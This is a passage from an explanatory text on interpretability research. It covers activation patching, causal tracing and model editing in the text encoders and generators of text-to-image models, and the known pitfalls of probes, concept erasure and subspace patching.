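2. Run "A clothed woman stands on the beach" and overwrite the state at the same position and layer with the saved one.
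3. Let the remaining layers and the image generator finish.
4. Compare the picture with those from the two unpatched runs.

If the picture moves towards the first prompt, the patched state contains information that later computation uses to distinguish the two prompts. The choice of prompts determines how specific that claim is. With "A clothed man" as the second prompt, the patch would also transfer the person's sex.

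The same procedure works on a whole layer, one attention head or one number. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats all of these as replacements of a subspace, a set of directions within the network's activity. For a single direction v of length 1, the patch is:

new state = target state + [v · (source state − target state)] × v

Researchers can patch a state from an intact run into a damaged one to test whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour, or patch a damaged state into an intact run to test whether the behaviour depends on it. The results differ when the network holds copies of the same information. If either of two states is enough for the generator, restoring one brings the picture back, but damaging one has no effect. Kim and No saw this lack of effect in Stable Diffusion 1.4 when they blanked the EOS state and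 the padding supplied the same content.

A patch can also transfer more information than the researcher intended. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image transformer trained to count objects. The paper took the state at an object's position in a picture with two objects and put it at the same object's position in a picture with one. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though the object was already in the second picture. By that depth, the state evidently carried information about the count as well as the object.

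### One early layer in CLIP

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct search for meaning inside a text encoder using patching. The study applied causal tracing, which restores parts of a damaged run, to Stable Diffusion and its 12-layer CLIP encoder. The captions described objects, artistic styles, colours and actions.

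For each caption, the researchers first generated a picture normally. They then added random noise to the input vectors of the subject, such as "Van Gogh", so that the picture no longer matched the caption. They repeated this damaged run while copying in the output of one layer at one token from the normal run. They used an automatic score to measure how well each picture matched the caption, and human ratings to decide what score counted as a recovery.

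In the text encoder, only the first attention layer at the subject's last token could restore the picture, and this was true for all four kinds of attribute. For a two-word name, that is the earliest point at which CLIP's causal mask allows the encoder to combine the whole name. In the image generator, many layers could restore the picture, and they differed between attributes.

The test may favour early layers. Noise in the subject's input vector spreads to later tokens as attention heads copy from it. Restoring the vector in the first layer leaves eleven more layers to copy the correct information, but by layer 10 most of the copying has already happened, so restoring one token's vector there has less effect. The result therefore shows where restoring one vector is enough, but a deeper layer could hold the same information spread over several tokens.

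Basu and colleagues had a second piece of evidence. They edited the encoder by changing the attention layer's output matrix W, starting from its original value W′, to minimise:

sum over caption pairs of |W × k − v|² + λ × |W − W′|²

Here k is the attention result at the subject's last token, v is the output that the replacement phrase would produce, and λ limits the change to the matrix. Editing the first layer removed styles and objects and updated facts. For captions about the US president, the pictures' similarity to the outdated name fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and their similarity to the new name rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same edit in the other eleven layers did not work.

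The finding depends on which encoder the generator uses. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found the single location again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SD-XL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. In SD-XL, restoring one state can repair only one of the two encoders. In T5, every token, including those before the damaged subject, can attend to it from the first layer on. These differences could explain why no single repair was enough, though the study did not test either explanation.

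The 2024 study also tested which layers of the generator take attributes from the text. These generators read the prompt through cross-attention layers, which normally all receive the same text states. The researchers gave a few neighbouring layers the states of a different prompt, for example one without the artist's name. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the input to two layers was enough to remove a style. In SD-XL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers controlled style. In DeepFloyd, the location varied with the prompt, so pictures of the British monarch and of the US president depended on different layers.

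The 2023 tracing had found that cross-attention layers were mostly unimportant, but the two methods test different things. Tracing tests whether one layer's output can repair a damaged picture, while the later method tests whether changing the input to a few layers can alter an intact one. A claim about location is incomplete unless it specifies the intervention used to test it.

### Which tokens carry an object

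Kaplan and colleagues patched the encoder's output, after all its layers had run, so their results concern tokens but not layers. They tested whether information passes between words and how the meaning of a single word or name is distributed among its tokens. They generated a picture from one token's state at a time and had a vision-language model check whether the picture showed the object. The main results are for FLUX schnell with T5, on 3,891 words and phrases.

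In 89% of cases, at least one token could produce the object by itself. For "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the state at "Gate" was enough. Usually only one or two tokens could do this, and in items of two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens could not. Replacing those tokens with padding rarely harmed a correct picture, and it reduced the share of prompts with wrong pictures from 16.5% to 13%. A probe that looks for "bridge" at the token "Bridge" could therefore succeed at a position the generator hardly needs.

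The researchers also trained a linear classifier to predict from a token's state whether the generator needed that state. The classifier was 83% accurate. Its labels came from an intervention, so unlike most probes, it predicts what the generator uses.

The evidence about separate words is less firm. The vision-language model's judgments matched people's on 93% of checked pictures of single items, but on only 81% when judging whether one word's picture contained another. With that many errors, the estimate that information crossed between words in 11% of pairs could be noticeably wrong. Information passed from later words to earlier ones as often as the reverse, which is consistent with T5's lack of a causal mask.

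### When an intervention misleads

An erasure guided by a probe can remove the wrong features if the probe has learned to rely on them. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this is likely even when the states contain features that would predict the concept perfectly. The probe will also use features that are correlated with the concept, and the erasure then damages them.

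In the earlier example with questions and instructions, the best probe scored harm + 3 × form. Projecting out that direction keeps 90% of any difference along the harm axis but only 10% along the form axis. A new probe on the same data would do no better than chance, so INLP would stop there. If the model's output then changed, the researcher would conclude that the model relies on harm, even though the erasure had mostly removed the difference between questions and instructions. Testing the erasure on harmful instructions and harmless questions would expose the mistake, because a probe could still tell the two apart, but comparing against random removal would not.

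Patching a chosen direction has a different weakness, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The patch can change the picture through a part of the state that is inactive for normal prompts. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first is +1 for nudity and −1 otherwise, but it has no effect on the picture. The second would affect the picture, but it is zero for every normal prompt. A researcher patches from a prompt with state (1, 0) into one with state (−1, 0) along the diagonal, the direction that weights both numbers equally. The result is (0, 1), and the picture changes because the second number is no longer zero.

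Neither number carries nudity to the generator. Patching the first alone has no effect, and patching the second alone replaces zero with zero. Patching along the diagonal changes the picture only because the difference in the first number switches on a dormant pathway through the second. Patching the whole state gives (1, 0) and leaves the picture unchanged, so comparing this result with the diagonal patch would reveal the problem. The risk is greatest when a training procedure searches for the direction that changes the output most, as some methods in localisation benchmarks do.

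Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the diagnosis in a published reply. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because explanations that most researchers would accept also meet it, and that the cases found in real models result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is about how often the problem occurs and what to call it, not about the arithmetic of the toy example. The comparison with a whole-state patch takes little compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes the middle position that a successful change of behaviour is evidence of causal influence but may have worked through an unintended pathway.

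Finally, a location found by tracing may not be the best place to make an edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for facts in language models that generate text. Earlier work had traced such facts to MLP blocks in the middle layers and edited them there. But for a given fact, the strength of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit at that layer would work.

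An edit can succeed in a layer that never stored the fact, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. If layer 3 adds +1 along some direction, an edit to layer 8 can add −2, and everything after layer 8 receives −1. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where a model stores a fact. The CLIP results are stronger evidence than most, because edits to eleven of the twelve layers failed. But that comparison used one editing method, which changed only attention matrices, so a different edit might have worked in a later layer.
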